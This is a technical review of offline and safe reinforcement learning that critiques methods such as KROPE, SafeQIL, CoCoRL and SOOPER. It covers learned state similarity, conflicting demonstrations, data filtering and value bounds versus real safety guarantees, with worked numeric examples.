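*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pseudometric Learning* (2021) learns a pseudometric, a distance that can be zero between two different states, by training two small networks together, one on state-action pairs and one on states alone. Like a critic, the networks learn from bootstrapped targets, and the method samples 256 actions to estimate part of each target. In a continuous task, the data will contain few if any of those actions for the given state, so the learned distance depends on extrapolation, as the critic's values do.

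The paper illustrates the method on a grid with walls and a single rewarding cell. The input gives each cell its own marker, so all pairs of cells start out equally far apart, and the method has to learn which cells are close from the recorded transitions and rewards. The data came from 500 episodes of a Q-learning agent that took some random actions, so they are more varied than typical demonstrations. On D4RL datasets, the networks' training errors fell steadily. This shows that the networks' outputs came closer to their own targets, but it doesn't show that the distances are correct.

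Pavse, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Offline Value Function Learning with Bisimulation-based Representations*, measured whether learned similarity improves value estimates. Their method, KROPE, estimates the value of a fixed policy from recorded data. It defines the similarity of two state-action pairs x and y as

k(x, y) = 1 − |r(x) − r(y)|/(r_max − r_min) + γ × (average similarity of the next pairs).

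A network learns a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each state-action pair, so that the product of two embeddings matches this similarity. The corresponding distance is k(x, x) + k(y, y) − 2k(x, y). If the task and the policy are deterministic, this equals 2/(r_max − r_min) times the discounted sum of the reward differences along the two paths. Multiplying the distance by (r_max − r_min)/2 therefore bounds the difference in value.

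When outcomes are random, the bound holds only after adding a constant, because KROPE samples the next pairs for x and y independently. Suppose the earlier gamble, which pays 10 one time in ten, pays out one step later. Two independent plays give different results 18% of the time, while a play differs from a certain loss only 10% of the time, so by this formula the gamble is more similar to a certain loss than to itself. The rescaled distance between the gamble and a certain loss is 0.09 when γ is 0.9, although their values differ by 0.9. Pavse and colleagues found that independent sampling still works well in practice. Omitting the constant matters more when setting limits, because V(t) + d can then be too low.

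Pavse and colleagues tested KROPE on 13 datasets, nine of them from D4RL, and repeated each test 20 times. They counted a normalised squared error of 10 or more as divergence. The comparison included fitted Q-evaluation (FQE), which applies the ordinary Bellman backup for a fixed policy using a neural network. It also included ROPE and DBC, two earlier methods based on bisimulation, and DR3, which regularises the critic's internal features without bisimulation.

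| Method | Datasets where it diverged | Datasets with an error of 0.1 or less |
|---|---|---|
| KROPE | 3 | 7 |
| DR3 | 4 | 1 |
| ROPE | 5 | 5 |
| FQE | 10 | 2 |
| DBC | 12 | 0 |

KROPE and ROPE were much more accurate than FQE, but DBC's failures show that a bisimulation objective alone does not ensure stability. Pavse and colleagues prove that the ideal KROPE embeddings make value estimation converge. The proof does not cover learning the embeddings, which bootstraps from its own estimates and can diverge. In a small example built to cause divergence, KROPE's learning diverged when it compared two problematic transitions with each other, while a single problematic transition destabilised FQE. If 10% of transitions are problematic, only about 1% of random pairs contain two problematic transitions.

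On the two tasks where Pavse and colleagues varied the settings, every KROPE run had an error of 1 or less. This robustness is useful offline, where nobody can check a setting against the policy's true value. But their theory assumes that the data cover every action the evaluated policy might take, and demonstrations do not cover the untried actions and unfamiliar states that need limits. None of the nine D4RL datasets consisted only of expert recordings.

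One of the smaller experiments on KROPE comes closest to testing it as a measure of similarity. The experiment used random tasks with 40 state-action pairs and compared differences in value with one minus the absolute cosine similarity of the embeddings. The correlation was almost perfect for KROPE and typically zero or negative for methods not based on bisimulation. Cosine similarity can therefore work well once a network has arranged the states by their rewards and consequences. This supports Papadopoulos and Vouros's plan to use learned descriptions. The experiment did not test states missing from the data, where the embedding would have to extrapolate.

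## When demonstrations disagree

Even with a good measure of similarity, two demonstrations can imply contradictory limits. Suppose one demonstration earns 1.9 from s2, as before, and another earns 0.9 from a state 0.1 away. If values change by at most L = 2 per unit of distance, the two returns can differ by at most 0.2, but they differ by 1. Halfway between the two states, the first demonstration implies a value between 1.8 and 2.0 and the second a value between 0.8 and 1.0, so no value fits both.

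The same test works on any dataset. The smallest L that reconciles all the recordings is the largest ratio of return difference to distance across all pairs of recorded states. Here that is 1/0.1 = 10. Raising L from 2 to 10 makes the interval from any single state five times as wide, even in regions where the recordings agree. In the earlier example, the bounds from s1, s2 and s3 together put a new state's value between 1.91 and 2.1. With L = 10, they put it between 0.9 and 2.9.

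The other way to reconcile the recordings is to keep L = 2 and assume that each return may be off by up to 0.4, which is enough because 0.2 + 2 × 0.4 = 1. The new state's interval is then 1.51 to 2.5, about half as wide as with L = 10. A larger L makes sense if the value really does drop sharply between the two states, and an error allowance makes sense if the returns are noisy. Neither is right if the two demonstrators were following different rules.

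The test can also miss a disagreement. If one driver passes an obstacle on the left, another passes on the right, and both earn 1.9, their returns are consistent although their actions conflict.

### Why recordings differ

Demonstrations disagree mainly because many tasks have several good solutions, chance can give the same action different outcomes, and demonstrators differ in skill and in the constraints they obey. *The Missing Touch* (2026), a study of touch feedback for people operating robots remotely, notes that pooling data from operators of unequal skill can degrade policy learning. *Multi-Modal Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Demonstrations* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates differing constraints with trucks and cars, which need to keep different distances from other vehicles.

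The record may also omit something the demonstrator reacted to. *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns* (2026) points out that demonstrations can be consistent given the operator's cues but appear inconsistent when the policy's inputs leave those cues out.

The right limit depends on the source. The table treats the two recordings as starting from effectively the same state.

| Source | Why the second recording earned 0.9 | Value the limit should reflect |
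|---|---|---|
| Several good solutions | The person took a longer route | 1.9 |
| Chance | The same action happened to fail | 1.4, if both outcomes are equally likely |
| Skill | The person fumbled | 1.9 |
| Constraints | The person obeyed a speed limit | 0.9 if the speed limit applies to the system, otherwise 1.9 |
| Missing context | A strong wind was blowing | 0.9 in wind, 1.9 in calm air |

All five rows contain the same two returns, so the returns alone cannot show which row applies.

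### How simple rules fail

Taking the highest return gives the right limit when returns differ because the other demonstrator was slower or less skilled, but it gives a limit that is too high when they differ by chance. The highest of four draws from a normal distribution is on average about 1.0 standard deviation above the mean, and the highest of 40 is about 2.2 above it. If returns from s2 average 1.9 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the limit would average 2.4 with four recordings and 3.0 with 40. Taking the lowest return would make the limit too low by the same amount. ILQ is less prone to this error because its limit comes from the critic's estimates, not from single returns.

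A rule that sets the limit by copying the nearest recorded state's return jumps between conflicting limits. Halfway between the two recorded states, a tiny movement or slight sensor noise changes the limit from 1.9 to 0.9. SafeQIL probably softens such jumps because its limit depends partly on the critic, which may blend the two recordings if trained on both.

An average may describe neither case. If the wind caused the difference, a limit of 1.4 is 0.5 too high in wind and 0.5 too low in calm air. Averaging actions can be worse. If some demonstrations steer left around an obstacle and others steer right, the average steers straight into it. *Versatile Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Cumulative Rewards* (2021) explains that policies able to represent only one way of acting learn such averages when trained by maximum likelihood, which makes the recorded actions as probable as possible.

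### SafeQIL with more demonstrations

Papadopoulos and Vouros trained SafeQIL on 40, 80, 160 and 320 human trajectories for two of their tasks. The table gives means and standard deviations over three seeds.

| Trajectories | PointGoal reward | PointGoal cost | CarPush reward | CarPush cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5.27 ± 1.85 | 34.22 ± 2.71 | −0.62 ± 0.65 | 57.20 ± 30.02 |
| 80 | 3.17 ± 0.95 | 29.50 ± 9.95 | −3.38 ± 2.97 | 58.10 ± 17.86 |
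| 160 | 11.30 ± 1.95 | 34.14 ± 10.66 | −2.63 ± 3.28 | 100.13 ± 10.22 |
| 320 | 6.64 ± 6.76 | 43.91 ± 8.40 | −1.67 ± 1.01 | 77.28 ± 44.47 |

They also calculated the trade-off ratio described earlier (cost reduction divided by reward loss), both from the means and with the one-standard-deviation adjustment.

| Trajectories | PointGoal, means | PointGoal, adjusted | CarPush, means | CarPush, adjusted |
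|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| 80 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| 160 | 0.52 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| 320 | 0.14 | None (cost above SAC's) | 0.32 | 0.20 |

On PointGoal, the ratio based on means improved up to 160 trajectories, while the adjusted ratio fell throughout. Between 40 and 160 trajectories, the average cost hardly changed and the reward more than doubled, almost reaching the demonstrators' 11.72. The adjusted ratio fell only because the standard deviation of the cost rose from 2.71 to 10.66. If the standard deviation had stayed at 2.71, the adjusted ratio would have risen to 0.43. With three seeds per condition, a difference in standard deviation at least this extreme would occur about 12% of the time even if the true variability had not changed.

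Papadopoulos and Vouros conclude that nearly every method they tested generally got worse with more data. For SafeQIL on PointGoal, however, the clearest change is an improvement. Reward rose by 3.9 standard errors from 40 to 160 trajectories, while cost rose by 1.9 standard errors from 40 to 320. On CarPush, cost was 2.3 standard errors higher with 160 trajectories than with 40, but only 0.6 higher with 320. SAC-GAIL, the imitation method in the comparison, had its lowest PointGoal cost with 320 trajectories.

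### Drift between recording sessions

Papadopoulos and Vouros suggest that human inconsistency caused the decline. They collected the data over several days and built the larger datasets by adding new trajectories to the old ones. They argue that a demonstrator's strategy drifts over time, producing different routes through the same obstacle layout and different actions in similar states. SafeQIL then retrieves conflicting limits for those states, and methods that infer a single set of constraints produce boundaries that are too broad or misplaced.

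On CarPush, the demonstrators' average reward rose from 7.46 in the smallest dataset to 8.96 in the largest. If each dataset contains all the smaller ones, the last 160 trajectories averaged 9.33, which is 25% more than the first 40. On PointGoal, the same calculation gives an increase of 15%. Part of any drift in the demonstrations was therefore probably improvement with practice, and better demonstrations alone should not make the learner worse.

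SAC-GAIL's results give the hypothesis some support. Its cost on CarPush rose from 87.97 with 40 trajectories to 148.19 with 160, a difference of 3.9 standard errors. SAC-GAIL does not use anchors, so conflicting limits cannot explain this increase, but inconsistent data might. Its cost then fell to 124.97 with 320 trajectories. Papadopoulos and Vouros suggest that SAC-GAIL can average out inconsistencies once it has enough data.

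Other explanations are possible. For SafeQIL on PointGoal, Papadopoulos and Vouros set the coefficient of the discriminator's gradient penalty to 0.01 for 40 trajectories, 0.05 for 80 and 0.0005 for 160. As in the earlier component tests, this retuning changes the discriminator, so the runs differ in more than their data. SafeQIL's critic also has only two hidden layers of 32 units, so it might fit a larger dataset poorly even if the demonstrations were consistent.

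The anchor formula could also be responsible. If the code follows it literally and selects the least similar demonstrated state, adding demonstrations can only leave the anchor unchanged or replace it with a less similar one. SafeQIL could then get worse with more data even if the demonstrator never changed strategy.

### A test that varies only inconsistency

A better experiment would fix the number of trajectories and vary how consistent they are. For example, demonstrators could record 160 PointGoal trajectories that pass the obstacles on the left and 160 that pass them on the right. One group of agents would learn from the left-hand set, one from the right-hand set, and one from 80 trajectories from each. The researchers would match the sets' average returns, tune the discriminator equally for every group, and count how often neighbouring states received conflicting limits.

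The mixture would also cover more states than either set alone, which could affect the results. A fourth group should therefore receive the same mixture with a route label added to every state, and the agent would be assigned a route at the start of each of its own episodes. If the label restored performance, the cause would be the conflict, not the wider coverage. With a standard deviation of about 10 in cost, detecting a difference of 10 with 80% power would take about 16 seeds per group.

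Separate runs could introduce chance outcomes, hide a sensor reading, or imitate clumsy control. *Hierarchical Policy Learning via Spectral Decomposition* (2026) models clumsy control as noise that combines slow drift with brief corrective movements. The drift is about twice as large in its severe setting as in its mild one. Bedi (2026), in *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics*, used a similar design to study imitation learning. He inserted known defects into 40% of a set of simulated demonstrations and trained every policy on 150 of them, so differences in the amount of data could not explain the results.

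### Recovering the missing context

Papadopoulos and Vouros propose adding recurrent networks to SafeQIL's policy and critics in future work. A recurrent network retains information from earlier steps, so it can distinguish two visits to the same state that followed different paths. If the demonstrator with a value of 1.9 reached s2 from the left and the one with a value of 0.9 reached it from the right, the critic could learn both values instead of averaging them.

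Memory would not help if the outcome depends on later chance, or if the missing context has no visible effect before the decision. Similar demonstrations are also harder to find when their histories have to match. The earlier coverage example needed at least 25 recorded positions for two coordinates. Covering every pair of current and previous positions to the same accuracy would take at least 625 recorded pairs, although many pairs could never occur.

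Better recording equipment can prevent some disagreements. *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns* presents PointHand, an interface that shows the operator a robot hand as a few points on its fingertips and joints. The policy can receive the same points as input, which gives it more of the information that guided the operator. In *The Missing Touch*, more detailed touch feedback produced more consistent datasets, even after the researchers pooled recordings from different operators. Neither approach can restore information missing from existing recordings.

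### Separating demonstrators

Qiao and colleagues sort the demonstrations by type of demonstrator, without needing labels, then infer separate constraints for each type. A density model estimates how likely each state and action is for each type, and the algorithm assigns a whole trajectory to the type that makes it most likely.

Judging whole trajectories helps because different demonstrators often behave alike some of the time. Suppose every step of a trajectory is 1.2 times as likely for a truck as for a car. If the two types are equally common, one step gives a 55% probability that the vehicle is a truck. Over twenty steps, the ratio grows to 1.2²⁰ = 38, which gives 97%. This calculation treats the steps as independent, but successive steps usually resemble each other, so the true confidence would be lower.

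The algorithm then trains a policy for each type under the constraints it inferred. The objective encourages consistent behaviour within a type and different behaviour across types. In grid worlds and simulated robot tasks, Qiao and colleagues report that it was better than the methods they compared it with at identifying demonstrators, obeying the true constraints and earning rewards.

They justify the sorting with a theorem that different policies always visit states and actions with different frequencies. Exact frequencies would therefore be enough to identify a policy, but the theorem does not guarantee that a model fitted to a few dozen trajectories will find the right groups. If wins and losses lead to different states, for example, the algorithm could separate lucky demonstrations from unlucky ones. In the earlier gamble, the lucky group would then have a limit of 10 for an action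 worth 1 on average.

Sorting the demonstrations by type would give s2 a value limit of 1.9 for one type and 0.9 for the other. Someone would still have to decide which type the system belongs to, because using a car's limit for a truck could be dangerous. Each group would also have fewer demonstrations, so the nearest anchor is likely to be further away.

### Intervals that allow for hidden context

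*Transfer Reinforcement Learning under Unobserved Contextual Information* (Zhang and Zavlanos, 2020) derives bounds that remain valid when the demonstrator could see something the learner cannot. Suppose half of all days are windy. An action earns 1.9 in calm air and 0.1 in wind, and the demonstrator takes it only on calm days. Every recording of the action shows a reward of 1.9, but a learner that took it every day would average 1. More recordings from this demonstrator would not correct the error, because the demonstrator never takes the action in wind.

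The data still restrict the answer. If rewards lie between 0 and 2, the action earned 1.9 on the half of days when the demonstrator took it and could have earned anything from 0 to 2 on the others. Its average reward over all days is therefore between

0.5 × 1.9 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.95 and 0.5 × 1.9 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.95.

Zhang and Zavlanos extend this reasoning to any finite set of actions and rewards by considering every possible assignment of rewards to actions (eight for three actions and two reward levels). They bound the probabilities of next states in the same way, then solve two optimisation problems to turn these limits into lower and upper bounds on the optimal values.

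During training, the Q-learning algorithm moves any estimate outside its interval to the nearest end. The correct value lies inside the interval, so the algorithm can still converge to it. In simulated robot navigation, Zhang and Zavlanos found that the intervals helped a learner use the demonstrations and learn faster. The learner also collected its own experience, which an offline system cannot do.

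The intervals can be wide. If the demonstrator took an action on 90% of days, only the other 10% are uncertain, but an action the demonstrator never took could earn anything in the reward range. A valid upper bound may therefore do little to limit the learned value of the untried action in s2, as with the planner who sees chance events in advance. Zhang and Zavlanos's method also requires a finite number of states and enough data to estimate the recorded frequencies accurately.

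### Learning from mixed quality

When most of the data comes from poor demonstrators, methods that stay close to common actions can suppress good ones. In *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2021) combined random and expert data for two simulated robots, always using a million samples in total. CQL's performance fell as the share of random data rose from 50% to 90%. The experiment did not isolate the effect of inconsistency, because the expert data also shrank from 500,000 samples to 100,000.

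Zhang and colleagues group similar transitions into clusters and draw from the small clusters more often than uniform sampling would. Each transition in a cluster of size n has a weight proportional to 1/n^η. If one cluster has 900 transitions and another has 100, uniform sampling draws from the small cluster 10% of the time. This rises to 25% with η = 0.5 and 50% with η = 1. The method also makes CQL less pessimistic by raising the values of recorded actions more strongly. They report better results than leading methods on most of their tasks, but the weighting depends only on how rare a transition is. If experts provided 90% of the data, it could emphasise mistakes in the other 10%.

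Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Non-Expert Demonstrations*, judge an action by where it leads instead of how often demonstrators took it. Their method, ODAF, allows an unrecorded action if the next state is within the support of the recorded states. For instance, ODAF can allow the untried action in s2 if it leads to s3. ODAF approximates this rule with a pessimistic estimate from several critics. Jiang and colleagues report that ODAF combined parts of different trajectories well on locomotion and maze tasks.

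For safety, ODAF requires only that the next state resemble recorded ones. This is reasonable when every demonstrator was careful. If some were careless, the data's support can also include hazardous states, and ODAF's support rule would not exclude actions that lead to them.

Another approach makes value learning less sensitive to bad data. *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption* (2023) modifies IQL by normalising the observations, using several critics, and replacing the squared error with the Huber loss. This loss grows with the square of small errors but only in proportion to large ones, so an extreme target has less influence. Suppose nine recordings show a return of 1.9 and a tenth recording shows 100 because of a faulty sensor. Minimising the squared error gives an estimate of 11.71, while minimising the Huber loss with a threshold of 1 gives 2.01.

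The Huber loss can also suppress a genuine rare reward. In the gamble that pays 10 one time in ten, it gives an estimate of 0.11 instead of the true average of 1. The paper reports that the Huber loss was very effective on corrupted data, but also cites earlier work in which it did no better than squared error on a set of small video games. Whether it helps probably depends on whether the extreme returns are errors.

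### Filtering the demonstrations

Removing suspect demonstrations before training, known as data curation, is simpler than changing the learning algorithm. Bedi tested seven automatic filters on a simulated task in which a robot arm picks up an object and carries it to a goal. Some defective demonstrations had small perturbations, such as trembling or ending early. In others, the arm dropped the object on the way.

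The table shows four of the filters. The detection score is the probability that a filter rates a random clean demonstration above a random defective one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The last column gives the success rate of policies trained on the dropped-object data after filtering.

| Filter | Detecting small perturbations | Detecting dropped objects | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outliers in summary statistics of actions | 0.97 | 0.54 | 35.3% |
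| Distance to the most similar trajectories | 0.87 | 0.86 | 48.0% |
| Agreement with the dataset's overall behaviour | 0.53 | 0.76 | 37.3% |
| Smoothness of movement | 0.48 | 0.24 | 27.3% |
| No filter | | | 36.0% |
| Perfect filter | | | 62.7% |

Small perturbations tend to cancel out over many demonstrations, but dropping the object is a systematic mistake that averaging does not remove. The best filter raised the success rate from 36.0% to 48.0%, which is 45% of the possible improvement, although Bedi describes it as about a third. The filter based on overall behaviour detected many of the drops but barely improved the policy. Bedi treats the success rates as preliminary because he used three seeds and a very simple simulator.

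Other recent results for filtering are more favourable. *Learning from the Best* (2026) reports that filtering partly by smoothness often matched or beat training on all the data. If the poor demonstrations in that paper's datasets were mostly unsteady, this can be compatible with Bedi's results. *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (2026) ranks demonstrations by the frequencies in their movements. Using this ranking to remove half of the demonstrations raised the average quality of the rest, and the metric ran orders of magnitude faster than two methods that use neighbour searches or trial runs of a policy.

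*TUCO* (2026) distinguishes filters that score demonstrations by their own properties from those that measure their usefulness for a target dataset or policy. *Quality over Quantity* (2026) takes the second approach, estimating how much each recorded action reduces error on a small set of trusted demonstrations. Removing poor recordings, including failures, improved its policies. *RoboDrop* (2026) checks whether a demonstration would change the policy in the same direction as clean data. On four real-robot tasks, it identified non-expert demonstrations better than the methods it was compared with. Its main comparison removed a fixed 20% of the data, but in practice the right proportion is unknown.

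These studies trained policies by imitation, so they do not show how filtering affects limits on learned values. Offline reinforcement learning may need less filtering for visible failures, because a demonstration with a dropped object also has a low return. But violating a hidden constraint may not change the return, in which case neither the reward nor a return-based filter would reveal the violation.

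Filtering can also remove demonstrations that should have been kept. A filter that favours typical behaviour may discard the action worth 5 that only one demonstrator in ten took. In the running example, deleting the recording worth 0.9 would make the data consistent with L = 2 again, whether the demonstrator fumbled or was working in a strong wind. If the wind was the cause, the narrower interval would give the wrong value whenever the wind blew.

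## What a bounded value function guarantees about safety

Even if the demonstrations agree and every limit on the critic is correct, the resulting policy may not be safe. The argument for safety is that the demonstrators behaved safely and states they never visited get low values, so a policy that avoids low values stays where the demonstrators were safe. Papadopoulos and Vouros extend the argument to recovery, reasoning that an action that leads back to safe-looking states should have a high value. But their SafeQIL agents violated the constraints on all four test tasks.

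### From safe demonstrations to a safe policy

A record without violations is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. If every run had a 7% chance of a violation, 40 independent runs would all be clean about 5% of the time. A demonstrated state may also have been safe only because of what the demonstrator did next. Driving 5 m behind a lorry may be safe if the driver is already braking, but accelerating could cause a collision. SafeQIL's discriminator takes only the state as input, so it rates the state the same whichever action follows.

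Unfamiliar states can be safe. A corridor that no demonstrator used may be as safe as the one they all used, and limiting its value would then lose reward without preventing harm. It is more dangerous when an unsafe state looks familiar. If a robot's sensors cannot detect ice, an icy floor looks the same as the dry floor in the demonstrations, so a limit meant for unfamiliar states barely applies.

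For the policy to avoid an unfamiliar state, that state's value must also be lower than the value of the safe alternative. Suppose the demonstrated action leads to s3, worth 1, and an untried action with the same immediate reward leads to an unfamiliar state that resembles s2. A limit of 1.9 still allows the unfamiliar state to have almost twice the value of s3, so the policy may choose the untried action.

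A policy that nearly always avoids low values can still leave the demonstrated region eventually. If it has a 0.1% chance of leaving at each step, it has a 39% chance of leaving at least once in 500 steps. Once outside, it has to act on value estimates for states where the data are sparsest.

### Equal values, unequal risks

A Q-value is an average over outcomes, so a limit on it does not limit the probability of any particular outcome. All three actions in the table have an expected return of 1.9.

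| Action | Return without a crash | Chance of a crash | Return after a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded action | 1.9 | 0 | none |
| Untried action, reward penalises crashes | 2.02 | 1% | −10 |
| Untried action, reward ignores crashes | 1.9 | 1% | 1.9 |

An upper limit of 1.9 permits all three actions, and maximising value does not favour the recorded one. Taking either untried action 100 times gives a 63% chance of at least one crash.

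Under some conditions, a value can limit the probability of harm, but this takes a lower bound on the policy's true return. Suppose no run can return more than M, and every crash gives a return of −K. A policy that crashes with probability p then earns at most (1 − p)M − pK on average. If its true expected return is at least v,

p ≤ (M − v)/(M + K).

With M = 2.1, K = 10 and v = 1.9, the chance of a crash is at most 1.7%. Raising K to 1,000 reduces this to 0.02%. An upper limit on the critic's estimate does not bound the chance of a crash, because a policy that crashes every time also satisfies it. The calculation also requires the reward to include the harm, but in SafeQIL's setting, where costs are hidden, it does not.

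A limit on expected cost restricts crashes more directly than a bound on the value function does. If each crash has a cost of 1, the probability of at least one crash cannot exceed the expected number of crashes, so limiting expected cost to 0.01 per run keeps that probability at or below 1%. Discounting weakens this guarantee. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a crash 50 steps ahead counts as only 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005, so a policy that was certain to crash then would still meet the limit. A γ closer to 1 gives distant crashes more weight.

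### Which action leads back

SafeQIL gives every action in an unfamiliar state the same limit, so the limit doesn't indicate which action leads back to the demonstrations. Suppose returning to the route is worth 2.44, while moving further away is worth 0 but is estimated at 3. Clipping both estimates at 1.9 makes them equal, so the policy has no basis for choosing between the two actions.

SafeQIL's softer penalty preserves the ranking even where the ranking is wrong. With φ = 0.5 and targets of 2.44 and 3, the estimates settle at 2.26 and 2.63, so the policy still moves away. The information needed for recovery has to come from the backups, but careful demonstrations contain no transitions that could supply it.

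### Inferring the hidden constraint

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning estimates the missing cost function. It fits a cost function that is low on the demonstrations and high on the other trajectories that the current policy produces, then trains the policy to maximize reward within the estimated constraint, and repeats both steps.

The method infers a constraint when the demonstrator passes up available reward. For example, if the untried action in s2 earns 5 and an expert repeatedly settles for 1.9, the method infers that something forbids the untried action. This reasoning requires a known reward and a demonstrator who was good at earning it. A mediocre demonstrator may have missed the opportunity, and the method would then infer a constraint that does not exist. Demonstrations provide no such evidence about a hazard that offers no reward, because even an unconstrained expert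 would avoid it.

Many different constraints can explain the same demonstrations. Methods usually look for the smallest set that explains them, but searching all combinations is intractable, so some use greedy approximations. Papadopoulos and Vouros describe variants that represent this ambiguity explicitly. VICRL estimates a probability distribution over constraints, while a confidence-aware version looks for constraints that, with a chosen probability, are at least as strict as the true ones. The confidence-aware version addresses the more dangerous error, which is a constraint that is too loose.

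In experiments, VICRL worked best where the hidden rule was a simple boundary. On PointCircle2, its cost was about 99% lower than that of PPO, the unconstrained algorithm it builds on, but on PointGoal1 its cost was no lower than PPO's. On the two object-handling tasks, it reduced costs but earned strongly negative rewards. An inferred constraint can therefore be too loose for one task and too restrictive for another.

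### A safe set built from demonstrations

*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presents CoCoRL, a method that learns safety constraints from demonstrations without knowing the demonstrators' rewards. It requires only that the demonstrators satisfied the same constraints, even if they had different goals.

CoCoRL summarises each demonstrator's policy by its expected discounted totals of features such as time spent near cyclists or above a given speed. It assumes that every hidden cost is a weighted sum of these features, with unknown weights. Suppose one driver has totals of (6, 2) and another has (2, 6). A policy with totals of (4, 4) has a cost halfway between theirs. Since both drivers are within the limit, so is this policy, whatever the weights are. For the same reason, every policy whose totals lie in the convex hull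 of the demonstrators' totals is within the limit, and CoCoRL looks for the one with the highest reward.

A policy with totals of (1, 1) lies outside the hull, although it involves less of both features. CoCoRL cannot treat less as safer, because the weights could be negative. For example, very low speed might be dangerous on a motorway. Lindner and colleagues prove that for any policy outside the hull, some constraint is consistent with all the demonstrations and makes that policy unsafe. An unfamiliar policy may still be safe, but nobody can certify it as safe without further information.

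They also prove that inferring a reward function instead of a constraint can be unsafe. Suppose crossing a junction earns 2 and costs 1, waiting earns 1 and costs nothing, and the expected cost may be at most 0.5. The best permitted policy crosses half the time. Any single reward function that makes this mixture optimal must give crossing and waiting equal values, so always crossing is also optimal, at twice the permitted cost. A policy that splits ties evenly meets the limit here, but it would still cross half the time if the limit were 0.1, and so exceed it. Bounding the values does not solve this problem, because equal values don't show how often the system may cross.

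CoCoRL's safety guarantee applies to expected cost, so individual runs can still exceed the limit. It also requires accurate feature totals. By Lindner and colleagues' formula, with 100 demonstrators, ten features, three constraints and a γ of 0.9, keeping the excess cost below 0.1 with 95% probability would require about 43,500 trajectories from each demonstrator. Allowing an excess of 1 reduces this to 435, but that excess is a tenth of the largest possible discounted cost in this example.

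In small grid worlds and a simulated four-way road junction, CoCoRL consistently returned safe policies, while the methods based on inferred rewards often did not. In the driving task, those methods usually avoided crashes, since crashes also lowered the reward, but they ignored speed limits and safe distances when these conflicted with the reward. CoCoRL remained safe when the goal changed from turning to driving straight ahead and when the surrounding drivers became more aggressive.

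The experiments used synthetic demonstrations, and CoCoRL needed about 200 of them to achieve high returns at the junction. With fewer, the optimiser sometimes failed to find a policy inside the hull, and the car stood still before the junction, which counted as safe but earned no reward. In the general theory, the safety guarantee does not depend on good demonstrators, but the proof that the method eventually finds the best safe policy assumes that they are varied and nearly optimal.

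### Keeping a way back

CoCoRL evaluates a policy as a whole, whereas learning model predictive control, developed by Rosolia and Borrelli, checks at every step that the system can return to a state from a past successful run. It stores these states, along with the remaining cost from each one, such as the time needed to finish. The controller plans a short distance ahead and accepts only plans that end in a stored state.

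The guarantee holds because the controller can repeat a past run. Suppose it has a plan that reaches a stored state in five steps. After taking one step, it still has the other four, and it can add the recorded action from the stored state to make a new five-step plan. The controller therefore always has a plan that satisfies the constraints. With an accurate deterministic model, explicit constraints and one successful initial run, the system never violates the constraints, and later runs perform at least as well as earlier ones.

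SafeQIL's anchor only resembles the unfamiliar state, while this method requires a route that reaches a demonstrated state. Such a route is much stronger evidence of recoverability. The method can also permit unfamiliar states along the route, provided they satisfy the constraints and the controller can return from them.

SAVED (Thananjeyan et al., 2020) adapts the idea to robots without an accurate model. It learns several neural-network models of the environment and estimates the region of states that resemble those in successful runs. It then simulates possible outcomes of each plan and rejects the plan if too many of them violate a constraint or end outside that region. In simulated tasks and knot tying on a surgical robot, SAVED achieved higher success rates and fewer constraint violations than the comparison methods. However, the guarantee no longer follows, because the predicted route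 and the region it must reach are both learned estimates.

### Bounding cost before handing over control

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, use a trusted but possibly inefficient policy as the way back. Before each action, their algorithm, SOOPER, adds the cost incurred so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost if the system takes that action and then hands control to the trusted policy:

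c + γᵗQ_c(s, a) < d.

Here c is the discounted cost so far, t is the number of steps taken, Q_c is the pessimistic estimate and d is the budget. If the inequality fails, the trusted policy chooses the action instead.

Suppose the budget is 1, γ is 0.9, and the system has incurred a cost of 0.3 in three steps. An action with a pessimistic cost of 0.8 gives a total of 0.3 + 0.729 × 0.8 = 0.88, so the system may take it. An action with a pessimistic cost of 1.2 gives a total of 1.17, which exceeds the budget and triggers the handover. The system can therefore treat two actions differently even if they have the same expected reward.

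SOOPER plans in a simulated environment where an episode ends whenever control would pass to the trusted policy. The final reward is a pessimistic estimate of what that policy would earn from there. The algorithm uses an upper bound on cost to determine what is safe and a lower bound on reward to determine whether a handover is worth avoiding.

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with a chosen probability, the expected discounted cost stays within budget in every training episode. The proof assumes that the true environment is among the plausible models, that the trusted policy satisfies the constraint under all of them, and that there are known limits on how quickly the environment, rewards and costs can change. Because the bound is on expected cost, an individual run can still cause harm. Wendl and colleagues leave high-probability limits on particular states to future work.

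The estimate can be severely pessimistic because it adds the environment model's uncertainty, multiplied by a constant, to the cost of each step. For a system with four state variables, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, γ = 0.99 and the remaining constants equal to 1, the theory requires a multiplier of 2,970. An uncertainty of 0.001 would then add about 3 to the predicted cost of every step, so the trusted policy might never give up control.

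The practical version of SOOPER estimates uncertainty from disagreement among neural networks. It stayed within the cost limit on five simulated tasks where the environment differed from the one used to train the trusted policy. In another test, the trusted policy was learned from two million recorded transitions on PointGoal1, and SOOPER improved it while satisfying the constraint. On a real remote-controlled race car, SOOPER roughly doubled the trusted policy's reward without exceeding the cost limit in five repetitions. Unlike SafeQIL, SOOPER had a cost signal. If the costs came from an inferred constraint, an error in that constraint would carry over into the guarantee.

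Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability*, predict the risk of a violation soon after each possible action. Their controller combines this risk, ρ, with the highest and lowest estimates from several critics:

Q_gate = (1 − ρ)Q_high + ρQ_low.

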